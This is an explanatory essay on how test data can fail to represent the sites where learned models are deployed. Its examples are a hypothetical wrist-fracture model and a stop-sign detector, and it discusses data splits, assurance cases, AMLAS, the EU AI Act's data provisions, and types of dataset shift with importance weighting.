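# Representativeness failures when learned models move between deployment sites

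## Learned models, deployment sites and assurance cases

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use learned models to read scans, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians and road signs in camera images. Before release, developers test a model on examples that were not used to train it. These usually come from the same places as the training examples, but the model may be used somewhere else, where it sometimes performs much worse. This is a representativeness failure, meaning that the test data did not adequately represent the place where the model was used.

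In a hypothetical case, a hospital trains a model to spot fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, on X-ray images. The model finds 90 of every 100 fractures on images the hospital kept back for testing, but only about 60 of every 100 when a clinic in another town installs it. The clinic's staff eventually discover that the model misses every fracture under a splint. A third of their patients arrive with a splint already on, compared with only 1 in 100 of the broken wrists in the hospital's images. The hospital's figure was correct for the hospital.

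### Training, tuning and testing

Models like this one come from supervised learning. The developer collects inputs, such as X-ray images, and gives each a label, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels as the output of an unknown function *f*, which the learning algorithm tries to approximate with a function *h*. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The developer also wants *h* to work on inputs outside the training data. A model can fail on those inputs because it has fitted the noise in its examples, so good performance on the training data is weak evidence that it will work on others.

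Developers therefore divide their data into three parts, for example 80, 10 and 10 per cent. They fit the model on the training set, choose among versions and settings on the tuning set, and estimate performance on the test set at the end. Many papers call the tuning set a "validation set", which sounds to a doctor like proof that the model is valid. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage the word for that reason. They prefer "internal testing" for testing on a held-out part of the developer's own data and "external testing" for testing on data from elsewhere, such as another institution. The wrist model passed an internal test but never had an external one.

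Records are usually split into training and test sets at random. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020), a paper on sea-floor depth data, explains that this method assumes the examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is a separate draw from the same source. If they are, the error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the error on further draws. The bathymetry team began with a random split and then found that its data were neither independent nor identically distributed. The method does not strictly need independence. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), it is enough for the training and test samples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged.

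Shuffling makes the training and test sets alike because every record is equally likely to land in the test set. Both sets end up with roughly the same mixture of machines, patients and habits as the archive. *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance* (2022) measures this similarity by training a classifier to recognise members of the training set and counting how many test samples it rejects. Random splitting had the lowest rejection rate of the four splitting methods compared.

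Suppose the wrist model finds 91% of fractures without a splint and none of those with one. At the hospital, where 1% of fractures are splinted, it finds 0.99 × 0.91 + 0.01 × 0, or about 90%. A random split keeps this 1% share in the test set, so missing every splinted fracture lowers the test result by less than one percentage point. At the clinic, where 33% are splinted, the same model finds 0.67 × 0.91 + 0.33 × 0, or about 61%. A bigger test set from the hospital would not have helped. With 100 fractures in the test set, the 95% margin of error on a figure of 90% is about six points either way, and with 10,000 it is about 0.6. But that margin covers only chance variation in sampling from the hospital's archive, so narrowing it gives no more information about the clinic.

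Developers can instead use a grouped split, which keeps all records from one patient, camera or town in the same set, so the test measures performance on groups that are new to the model. Scores from grouped and random splits can differ widely. *Becoming Good at AI for Good* (2021) describes a collection of satellite scenes for assessing building damage in which the same 19 disasters appear in the training, test and hold-out sets, although the next disaster will probably strike elsewhere. Later studies found that performance dropped drastically when a trained damage classifier was applied to an unseen location, even one in the same region. With images from fixed cameras, results were much worse when researchers split the data by camera location, and worse still when they split by ecosystem. In the language-processing experiments of *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), random splits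 consistently overestimated performance on new samples.

The right way to split data depends on where the model will be used, and a random split is sometimes right. *Beyond IID* gives the example of an analyst whose model will score transactions from the same historical pool that supplied the training data. A random split suits that job, and a split by date would make the model look worse than it is. But developers often lack a precise statement of what their data are a sample of. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) built a new test set for a well-known image collection. It had no exact definition of the source distribution to draw from, so it could only repeat the original collection procedure as closely as possible.

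### Data in place of a specification

In conventional safety-related software, engineers write high-level requirements, which state what the system must do, and break them down into low-level requirements, which tell the programmer how to do it, often in formulae or pseudo-code. A reviewer can check the program against these low-level requirements. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, point out that a learned model has no such written requirements for its behaviour, and they propose treating the training data as an abstract form of them. They list nine areas in which an assessor needs confidence in the data, including whether the data relate to the intent of the high-level requirements, are sufficient, and cover abnormal as well as normal conditions. They regard the list as a minimum and do not claim that it is complete.

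Banks and Ashmore use the example of a fictional unmanned aircraft that must recognise when it has landed on rough ground. Its training data come from a light aircraft landing on various surfaces in various weather, and they suggest that where the data are sparse, operators may have to restrict the aircraft's use until they can collect more. On this view, a gap in the data is an easily overlooked gap in the specification. Nobody at the invented hospital decided that the wrist model need not work on splinted wrists. The exclusion followed from what was in the archive, so reviewers had no written statement to question.

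### Performance measures on 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital runs the wrist model on 1,000 patients, with these results:

| | Flagged by the model | Cleared by the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fracture | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of fractures that the model flags (90 of 100, or 90%), and specificity is the share of unbroken wrists that it clears (810 of 900, also 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 180, or 50%. This surprises many people who have read that the model is "90% accurate".

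Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. Splints aside, suppose the clinic X-rays wrists on slighter suspicion, so that only 20 patients in 1,000 have a fracture. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the model flags 18 of the 20 fractures and 98 of the 980 sound wrists, so its positive predictive value is 18 in 116, or about 16%. A doctor who had learned at the hospital to take flags seriously would be right to doubt most of them at the clinic. Prevalence also affects more accurate tests. In a table in *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results*, a test with 95% sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of 95% when half the patients are ill and 68% when a tenth are.

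Sensitivity and specificity may not carry over from one site to another. In theory they do not vary with prevalence, but *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment* notes that this assumes nothing except disease status affects the test result, and splints affect the result of this test.

All of these figures also depend on the decision threshold, which somebody chooses. The model produces a score between 0 and 1 and flags a case when the score reaches the threshold. With a lower threshold, the model might catch 96 fractures instead of 90 but flag 180 sound wrists instead of 90, which would raise sensitivity to 96% and lower specificity to 80%. *Development and validation of prediction model to estimate 10-year risk* describes a threshold of 0.5 as resting on the often incorrect assumption that a false alarm and a missed case matter equally.

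To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is also the share of pairs of one broken and one sound wrist in which the broken wrist has the higher score, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. Because only the ranking matters, halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, but an alarm set at 0.5 would never go off. A high AUC therefore does not imply accurate probabilities, as *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning* also notes. Calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, is a separate property.

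### Assurance cases

In aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries where lives depend on a system, developers present test results as part of an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system will work as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

Many people write such arguments in the Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram notation from the University of York that dates from the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its parts. A goal is a claim. Smaller claims support it, and references to evidence support the smallest claims. Context sets the scope of a claim and of the whole argument beneath it. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. For the wrist model,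 the claim might be that it finds at least 85% of scaphoid fractures, and the context would be a description of the hospital's emergency department. The evidence would be the test report, and one assumption would be that staff take the X-ray before they fit a splint.

If the clinic adopted this case unchanged, the test report would still be accurate, but the stated context would be false. A careful reader could at least notice the written assumption about splints and object. But an author can write down only the assumptions someone has thought of, and the notation does not supply the missing ones. The working group stresses that drawing an argument does not make it true. Similarly, the international standard on assurance cases, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), specifies terms and a top-level structure but sets no requirements for the quality of the content.

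### The six stages of AMLAS

For learned components, the University of York has developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. It deals mainly with supervised learning; in their later paper Paterson and colleagues set large language models aside. That paper follows one example, a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs, through the six stages:

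1. Safety assurance scoping. Engineers describe the system and its operating environment and state what safety demands of the component. The car must correctly detect a stop sign on its path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it.
2. Safety requirements. They turn that demand into quantities they can measure on a model, for performance and for robustness. Here the model must reach a set score for detecting and locating signs, and must keep it up across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscured signs and damage.
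3. Data management. They specify, collect and check data against four criteria: relevance (match to the operating environment and system), completeness (coverage of the listed conditions), accuracy (sound measurements and labels) and balance (enough samples of each class).
4. Model learning. Developers train candidate models, try them on internal test data, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification. Engineers run the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen, with difficult cases deliberately over-represented. In the example they add fog until the model no longer meets its requirement, and compare that level with the fog they expect on the road.
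6. Deployment. They test the component on its real hardware, keep a log of the assumptions behind it and monitor whether those assumptions continue to hold.

Work at one stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use in clinics revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly found cancer but marked too little on the tissue map. This discovery led engineers to reopen the hazard analysis from stage 1.

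The secrecy in stage 5 is sensible because it stops developers from fitting their model to the test. But it doesn't control where the data come from. A team could withhold a random tenth of one hospital's archive from all developers and still learn nothing about a clinic where splints are common. In AMLAS, the description of the environment in stage 1 and the criteria in stage 3, especially relevance, protect the clinic. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description is particularly hard to produce for open, complex environments. They also list how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question.

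### What counts as a deployment site

A deployment site is the place and circumstances in which people use a model. It may be a hospital, a clinic, a city, a fleet of vehicles or a group of users, and it includes the equipment, the people and their practices. The definition needs to be this broad because a new machine can matter as much as a new location. Hawkins and colleagues note that different types of X-ray machine, and different configurations of the same type, may perform differently. They also treat how closely an independent clinician checks a model's output as part of the environment.

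Their most telling example concerns models that predicted deaths among COVID-19 patients in intensive care. The predictions were highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which changed with demand and capacity. When beds run short, a ward may admit only the sickest patients. A model that was sound in March can then be applied to a different population in April, as if it had been moved to another site.

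Every test takes place at a particular site, on past cases, and every assurance case applies the results to other sites or cases. A developer can therefore hardly avoid relying on evidence from elsewhere, which raises the question of when evidence from one site supports a claim about another.

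## What it means to call a dataset relevant or representative

"Representative" has several meanings, and a dataset can satisfy one but fail another. Test results are usually said to carry over to another site when the data are representative of it, so this claim depends on which meaning is intended.

*Representative sampling* (Kruskal and Mosteller, 1979) began a series of four papers on how people use the word "representative". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarises the senses Kruskal and Mosteller found, one of which is unsupported praise. It gives a recent example from the documentation of a 2021 dataset of questions about time, whose creators called it "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information" because they had sampled it from large Wikipedia passages. Such praise is no use in an assurance case,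 but four other senses can be useful there.

### Four senses of the word

A random sample is representative because of how it is drawn. Chance alone decides which members of the population are included, so nobody's preferences or convenience can tilt the selection. Any one sample may still be a bad one. If 1% of broken wrists arrive in splints, a random sample of 100 broken wrists has a 37% chance of including none in a splint. But random samples match the population on average, even on features that nobody thought to record. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) quotes the statistician Margaret Hogg, who held that only a random sample lets one argue from the features one has checked to those one cannot check.

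A miniature is a dataset with the same proportions as the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to his colleagues in 1895, compared such a sample to a small barrel with the same mix of contents as a very large one. Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match the population on every variable at once, because it would also have to match on every combination of variables. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe researchers who tried to balance the demographics of ImageNet, a large image collection, but could do so for only one attribute at a time, because combinations such as race and gender left too few pictures in each group. Whoever builds a miniature therefore has to choose which features it will match.

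Coverage means that every important kind of case is present, whatever its share. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare it to Noah's Ark.

Data that is representative enough for one purpose may not be for another. Chasalow and Levy repeat an old teaching example in which someone wants the average length of people's right arms and already knows the lengths of their left arms. Measuring the right arms of a few people whose left arms are closest to the average gives a very good estimate, but those people would be useless to a tailor who needs to know the longest sleeve to stock.

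### Fog, proportions and coverage

Suppose that 1 in 200 of the video frames in which a car's camera records a stop sign has dense fog. A detector finds 96% of the signs in clear air and 50% in fog. One team tests it on 2,000 frames with the same proportion of fog, so 10 are foggy, and the detector scores about 96%. Another team wants to cover the hazard, so it tests the detector on 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy frames, and the score is 73%.

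The 73% is a badly wrong estimate of how often the detector works on this road. But the miniature is nearly useless for estimating how well the detector works in fog. If the detector finds signs in 5 of 10 foggy frames, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 81%, compared with 47% to 53% if it finds them in 500 of 1,000.

The second team can recover the overall figure of about 96% by weighting its two results by their real shares (0.995 × 96% + 0.005 × 50%). Survey statisticians have worked this way since the 1930s, when Jerzy Neyman shifted attention from the representative sample to the representative method. Chasalow and Levy explain that such a method can give members of the population unequal chances of selection, provided the statistician knows those chances and can correct for them. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts in the United States that deliberately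 over-sampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, weighted the answers back to national proportions, and called the result representative.

The weights depend on the site, however. In a valley where a tenth of the frames are foggy, the same detector would find 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 91%, short of the 95% that Paterson and colleagues require in their stop-sign example. The team with the covering dataset could calculate this in advance if it knew how foggy the valley was, and if the detector performed as well in the valley's fog as in the test fog. The team with the miniature would have only ten frames from which to estimate the detector's performance in fog.

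### A relation with four places

Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can "rarely stand alone". At least four things have to be filled in before a claim of representativeness is true or false: the data, the target population, the task and the tolerance. For a test set, one way to write the relation is

|R(D) − R(P)| ≤ ε

where R(D) is the model's result on the dataset D, R(P) is its result on the population P, both measured on the same task, and ε is the largest difference that the users can accept.

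For the invented wrist model, R(D) was 90% at the hospital and R(P) was about 61% at the clinic, so the archive failed to represent the clinic at any tolerance below 29 percentage points. If the task is narrowed to wrists without splints, the model finds 91% at both sites, even though the archive and the clinic are unchanged. A claim that data are representative is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the deployment site, the task and the tolerance.

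Whether a dataset is representative also depends on the model. A different model that found 90% of fractures with or without a splint would perform equally well at both places, so the archive would be suitable for testing it. This is difficult for whoever collects the data, because they have to judge the archive before the model exists. Training data must meet a stricter requirement, since the developer will use them to choose among many candidate models that may depend on different features.

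People often leave the target population unstated or change it. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", yet they sought one with few Black or foreign-born residents, and they excluded the Black residents from their results. Newspapers and churches then discussed the book as a description of the whole country. Developers make a milder version of this mistake when they split an archive at random and call each part representative. Each part does represent the archive, as Chasalow and Levy note, but many readers take the word to mean representative of the site where the model will be used.

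The AMLAS data criteria combine several of these senses. Completeness is a form of coverage. Balance, in the road-sign example, means an equal number of samples for each sign in the Highway Code. A balanced dataset therefore can't be a miniature of real roads, which have far more speed-limit signs than warnings about particular animals. To balance their data, the developers in the example discard some of their speed-limit signs and merge the rare wildlife warnings into a single class. Balance and miniature don't conflict as long as each dataset has its own task. Training may well go better with equal numbers, but estimating how often the car will miss a sign requires the proportions found on the road, or weights that restore them.

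### The road-sign example as published

In the AMLAS example of a car that will drive on British roads, Paterson and colleagues set two relevance requirements for the data. DR1 requires all images to be "sufficiently representative" of those the vehicle's own camera will capture in operation. DR2 reads: "All road signs in images shall be road signs found on UK roads."

For DR1, the evidence is that the target vehicle's camera, though different, has comparable performance characteristics, and that the images have identical resolution. For DR2, Paterson and colleagues report that the images come from Germany and so include some signs that do not apply in the UK. Someone will have to find those images in the datasets and remove them. The example illustrates a method and is not the safety case of a real car, so it would be unfair to expect full documentation. It is still the published model of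 a relevance argument, and engineers will copy it.

Images with identical resolution have the same number of pixels. This matters because a model trained on sharp images may do badly on coarse ones. But the number of pixels that fall on a sign also depends on the lens. At 80 metres, the distance at which the stop-sign requirement begins, a sign 75 cm across is about 16 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image if the lens takes in 60 degrees. If the lens takes in 100 degrees, the sign is only about 8 pixels wide in an image of the same resolution.

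"Comparable performance characteristics" may or may not include the angle of view, because the phrase comes with no list of characteristics. It also comes with no tolerance, in the sense used above, for how far they may differ. The evidence also omits the camera's position on the vehicle, although the earlier guidance from Hawkins and colleagues offers representative sensor positioning as a model relevance requirement, meant to exclude images from very high or very low viewpoints.

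The evidence for DR2 describes filtering that the team has yet to do. If the team does it well, every remaining sign will be of a kind found in Britain, which is all that DR2 requires. A red octagonal stop sign on a street in Munich would pass, even though it stands on the right-hand side of the road and British drivers would usually look for it on the left, because DR2 covers only the signs and not their surroundings. Filtering also cannot supply British signs that Germany lacks, but the balance requirement gives some protection here, because an empty class would show up in the count.

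*Sufficiency of training data*, by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, uses the same two countries but seems to make the opposite point, that a dataset with only German road signs "would not be Relevant" for a system intended for UK roads. The two texts are compatible if the filtered images contain only signs that both countries share. Even then, performance would have to be measured to know whether the filtered images are good enough, and neither the filter nor the camera comparison includes such a measurement.

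Hawkins and colleagues ask developers who collect data from a system similar but not identical to the intended one to record the compromise and justify why the data remain valid. A team that uses American hospital records for a British prognosis system should state how demographics, policies and equipment differ and how those differences affect the data's validity. By that standard, the road-sign argument is incomplete because it includes two differences, the camera and the country, but not their effect on the detector. The argument would be stronger with results from the vehicle's own camera on British roads.

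### The five premises

The road-sign example supports only part of a longer argument, which runs from "the data match the context" to "the model will perform at the site as it did in testing". Written out in full, this representativeness argument has five premises:

1. The developers have described the context of use. This is false if the description is missing or describes somewhere else, as when the clinic adopts the hospital's safety case.
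2. The description lists every feature on which performance depends. A single unlisted feature that changes the error rate, such as a splint, is enough to refute it.
3. The data match the context on those features. Measurements at the site can refute this by showing a different mix, for example fog in a tenth of the frames instead of 1 in 200.
4. Held-out test results therefore predict results at the site. A test on the site's own cases refutes this if the result differs from the original one by more than the tolerance and more than chance would explain.
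5. The context, including how people use the output, stays as described. A garage that replaces a camera with another model makes this false, and so does a driver who stops watching for stop signs because the car usually brakes for them.

"Match" in the third premise has to cover combinations of features as well as each feature alone. Suppose that a tenth of the frames are foggy and a fifth are dark, both in the data and on the road, so a table that lists the features one by one shows a perfect match. Suppose also that fog occurs only by day in the data but only at night on the road. If the detector finds 97% of signs on clear days, 90% in daytime fog, 90% on clear nights and 40% on foggy nights, it finds about 95% of signs in the data and 91% on the road.

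AMLAS does ask for combinations of conditions. In the road-sign example, the data must represent each viable combination of six listed conditions, from rain to damaged signs. Each condition has three or four levels, which gives up to 1,728 combinations for every type of sign. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 in a similar example with 43 types of sign, and accept that covering every combination is impossible for most practical systems. Developers should then identify the gaps and argue that they do not matter. In the road-sign example, there were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones. Somebody must then also defend the claim that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does.

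The second premise is the hardest to support. It is a claim about every feature, so one counterexample refutes it and no number of successful checks can prove it. The six features omit snow and dirt on the lens, for instance. Paterson and colleagues call their list a set of potential features and require a justification that the final set is sufficient. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the view that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features. That definition seems right, but it leaves open how anyone would know that the list of features is complete.

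A random sample from the site itself avoids this difficulty. If the clinic tests the wrist model on 500 broken wrists drawn at random from its own patients, about a third of them will have splints, even if nobody has considered splints. The result estimates performance at the clinic directly, without a list of features. The fifth premise is still needed, because the sample comes from the past. Drawing and using such a sample also requires access to the site and reliable labels for its cases. A developer without these must rely on a miniature or on coverage, both of which need the list.

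The fourth premise differs from the others because it contains an inference. If the first three were strictly true and the test were sound, the two results could differ only by chance. A gap too large to be chance means that an earlier premise is false or that the test was faulty, perhaps because copies of the same image had ended up in both the training and test sets. The clinic's staff could not tell which from the gap alone, so they would still have to find the splints.

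### The European Union's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same vocabulary in its conditions on the data behind high-risk AI systems. Under Article 10(3), training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the system is intended to be used. A provider may meet these conditions with a combination of datasets. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system is intended to be used, to the extent that the intended purpose requires.

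These provisions fill three of the four places: the data, the people and setting, and the purpose. For the fourth, the tolerance, they require only that the data be sufficiently representative, without specifying how much is sufficient. Technical standards may eventually give providers something more definite, but they are late. Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites their delayed preparation as one reason compliance has been a heavier burden than expected.

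Under Article 42(1), authorities presume that a high-risk system complies with the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if the provider has trained and tested it on data that reflect the specific setting in which it is meant to be used. The provider earns this presumption by supporting the third of the five premises, that the data match the context. The presumption covers a duty about data and does not establish that the system will work at a given site. It also applies to the setting the provider intends, so it gives little assurance to a hospital that uses the system in a different one. The Act places separate duties on deployers, the organisations that use such systems.

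The 2026 regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it makes the first formal amendments since the Act's adoption, so the Act did not change in 2025. The regulation, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaces Article 10(1) and 10(6), deletes 10(5) and adds a third paragraph to Article 42. It leaves Articles 10(3), 10(4) and 42(1) unchanged.

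Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, which would otherwise have come under these rules on 2 August 2026. For high-risk systems built into products covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Medical devices are in Section A, so a commercial version of the wrist model would normally have until then. How far Article 10 will apply to these products is not yet settled, because the amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where equivalent product rules may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15.

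The road-sign detector falls outside Article 10 for a different reason. Motor vehicles are listed in Section B of the same annex, and only a few other articles of the Act apply directly to high-risk systems in products listed there.

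## Types of dataset shift and what each lets a developer claim

The third premise of the representativeness argument requires the data to match the context, but they rarely match completely. When they do not, a developer can make a weaker claim, that the data differ from the deployment site in one known way and otherwise match it. Each type of dataset shift is a claim of this kind. If the claim is true, the developer may be able to use the old test result to predict the model's performance at the site.

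### Two ways to factor one distribution

Let x stand for an input, such as an X-ray image, and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the frequency of each combination of the two. Dataset shift, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, is any difference between the joint distribution in the training data and the one the model meets in use. There are two ways to split this distribution into factors:

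P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input given the label. The two products are always equal. The model flagged 180 of the 1,000 wrist patients in the earlier table, and half of those, 90 patients, had a fracture. Counting the other way, 100 patients had a fracture and the model flagged 90% of them, which is also 90.

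Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays fixed. The new site has a different mix of inputs, but any particular input has the same probability of each label as at the original site. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones.

Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. For example, more patients have the disease, but it looks the same in those who have it.

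Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Butler and colleagues mention the redefinition of sepsis, which replaced criteria based on inflammation with criteria based on failing organs. The same measurements could count as sepsis under one definition but not the other.

A developer can rarely claim covariate shift and prevalence shift for the same move. For a disease that is either present (y = 1) or absent (y = 0), Bayes' rule gives

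P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(y=1) / P(y=0)] × [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)]

Under prevalence shift, an image's likelihood ratio stays fixed but the prior odds of disease change, so the same image implies a different probability of disease unless it settles the diagnosis on its own. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic, a patient with the same cough is much more likely to have pneumonia.

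Many researchers decide which assumption is more natural by asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. A disease can become more common without changing the way it produces symptoms, so prevalence shift is the more natural assumption for diagnosis. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would have been, but a laboratory result would not. The answer can differ even for two labels on the same photograph of a mole, because a biopsy result reflects the disease that caused the mole's appearance, whereas a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is an effect of that appearance.

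### Different meanings of the same names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected definitions of covariate shift and found that they conflicted. Most require P(y | x) to stay fixed, but Cieslak and Chawla's definition requires it to change. Another paper gives two definitions that are not equivalent.

Recent papers still use these terms inconsistently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls a change in P(y) "semantic shift", which sounds like a change in what the labels mean. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as a problem in which the label causes the input, but *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which adopts their terminology, treats predicting labels from medical images as a problem in which the input causes the label. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026)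 classes differences between scanners as covariate shift, while Butler and colleagues use imaging equipment as an example of a change in P(x | y). Treating scanner differences as covariate shift assumes that identical pixels imply the same probability of disease on both scanners, which may well be false if the scanners render the same disease differently.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define prevalence shift as a change in P(y) with P(y | x) preserved. Taken literally, this makes it a kind of covariate shift and contradicts Lipton and colleagues' definition. It seems to be a slip, because the team simulates prevalence shift by resampling images according to their labels, which preserves P(x | y). But a reviewer of an assurance case should ask which factor the author believes is fixed,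 whatever the author calls the shift.

### Five shifts in medical images

Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, of which the image X is an imperfect measurement. This lets them separate a change in patients from a change in scanners, which can look alike in the pixels. They describe five types of shift:

| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Correction | Data the correction needs |
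|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | The mix of anatomies, for example through age or sex | How anatomy produces images, and how images receive labels | Often none for the model; otherwise weights on the inputs | Unlabelled site images, and development data that cover every kind of case |
| Prevalence shift | How common each label is | The appearance of each class | Weights on the classes, or adjusted probabilities | The site's prevalence, or enough unlabelled site images to estimate it |
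| Annotation shift | The label that an image receives | The images | New labels under one policy | Cases that both sets of annotators have labelled |
| Manifestation shift | How the disease appears in the anatomy | Prevalence and equipment | None without strong assumptions | Labelled cases from the site |
| Acquisition shift | How anatomy appears in the image | Anatomy and disease | Common resolution, adjusted brightness or more complex harmonisation | Images from the site's equipment, ideally of the same patients or test objects |

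Population shift is the mildest type of shift, since a model that has learned the right relation remains valid. Its average score can still change, because it will make more errors at a site where more patients have difficult anatomies, even if it performs as well as before on each kind of patient.

Castro and colleagues treat selection separately because it comes from how someone gathered the data, not from a difference in the world. Random selection does no harm. Selection based on the image, such as discarding blurred scans, has effects like those of population or acquisition shift, and selection based on the label has the effects of prevalence shift. Selection based on both is worse because it can create an association that does not exist among patients. Suppose a research archive keeps a wrist X-ray if it shows arthritis or the patient has a fracture. Every wrist without arthritis in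 that archive is broken, so a model trained on it could learn that the absence of arthritis is a sign of fracture.

### Weights on the inputs

Under covariate shift, the developer can give each old example a weight that reflects how common such inputs are at the site. Lipton and colleagues credit this method, importance weighting, to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. If p is the distribution of the development data and q that of the site, the weight is

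w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

The weighted average loss on the development data then equals the average loss at the site, apart from sampling error. This is because P(y | x) appears in both joint distributions, q(x)P(y | x) and p(x)P(y | x), and cancels when one is divided by the other. The earlier fog correction, which weighted clear and foggy frames by their shares on the road, is a simple case with two kinds of input.

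A developer can apply the weights to a test result to predict performance at the site, or to the training data to fit a new model. Neither use requires labels from the site. Developers cannot count how often each exact photograph occurs, so they estimate the weights with a statistical model or base them on a few recorded conditions, such as day and night. Weights based on recorded conditions correct only for those conditions, so developers must still assume that their list of features is complete.

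Weighting also fails if P(y | x) has changed. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that loses accuracy at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs have a different distribution and reweight them, but this helps little. They then discover that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, and solve the problem by calibrating the measurements.

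Even when its assumptions hold, weighting costs precision. Suppose that a test set has 950 images from the day and 50 from the night, and that half of the images at the site will be night images. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night image gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

which here is 1,000² / (950 × 0.53² + 50 × 10²), or about 190. The 1,000 images therefore carry about as much information about the site as 190 images drawn from the site itself. This approximation assumes that results vary as much by day as by night. If a detector finds 96% of signs by day and 80% by night, the estimate for the site is 88%, with a 95% margin of error of nearly six points, and the test set is worth only about 130 images from the site. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 night images.

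With 999 day images and one night image, the effective sample size is four. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a general version of this problem. One error bound for weighted classifiers depends on a measure of the divergence between the two distributions. When the distributions are too far apart, this measure becomes infinite and the bound no longer holds.

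### Cases absent from the development data

If the test set has no night images, p(x) is zero for inputs that occur at the site, so the importance weight is undefined and there is no image to apply it to. A detector could produce the same daytime results whether it finds 95% or 20% of signs at night. Unlabelled night images would show how often the detector reports a sign, but not how often it is right.

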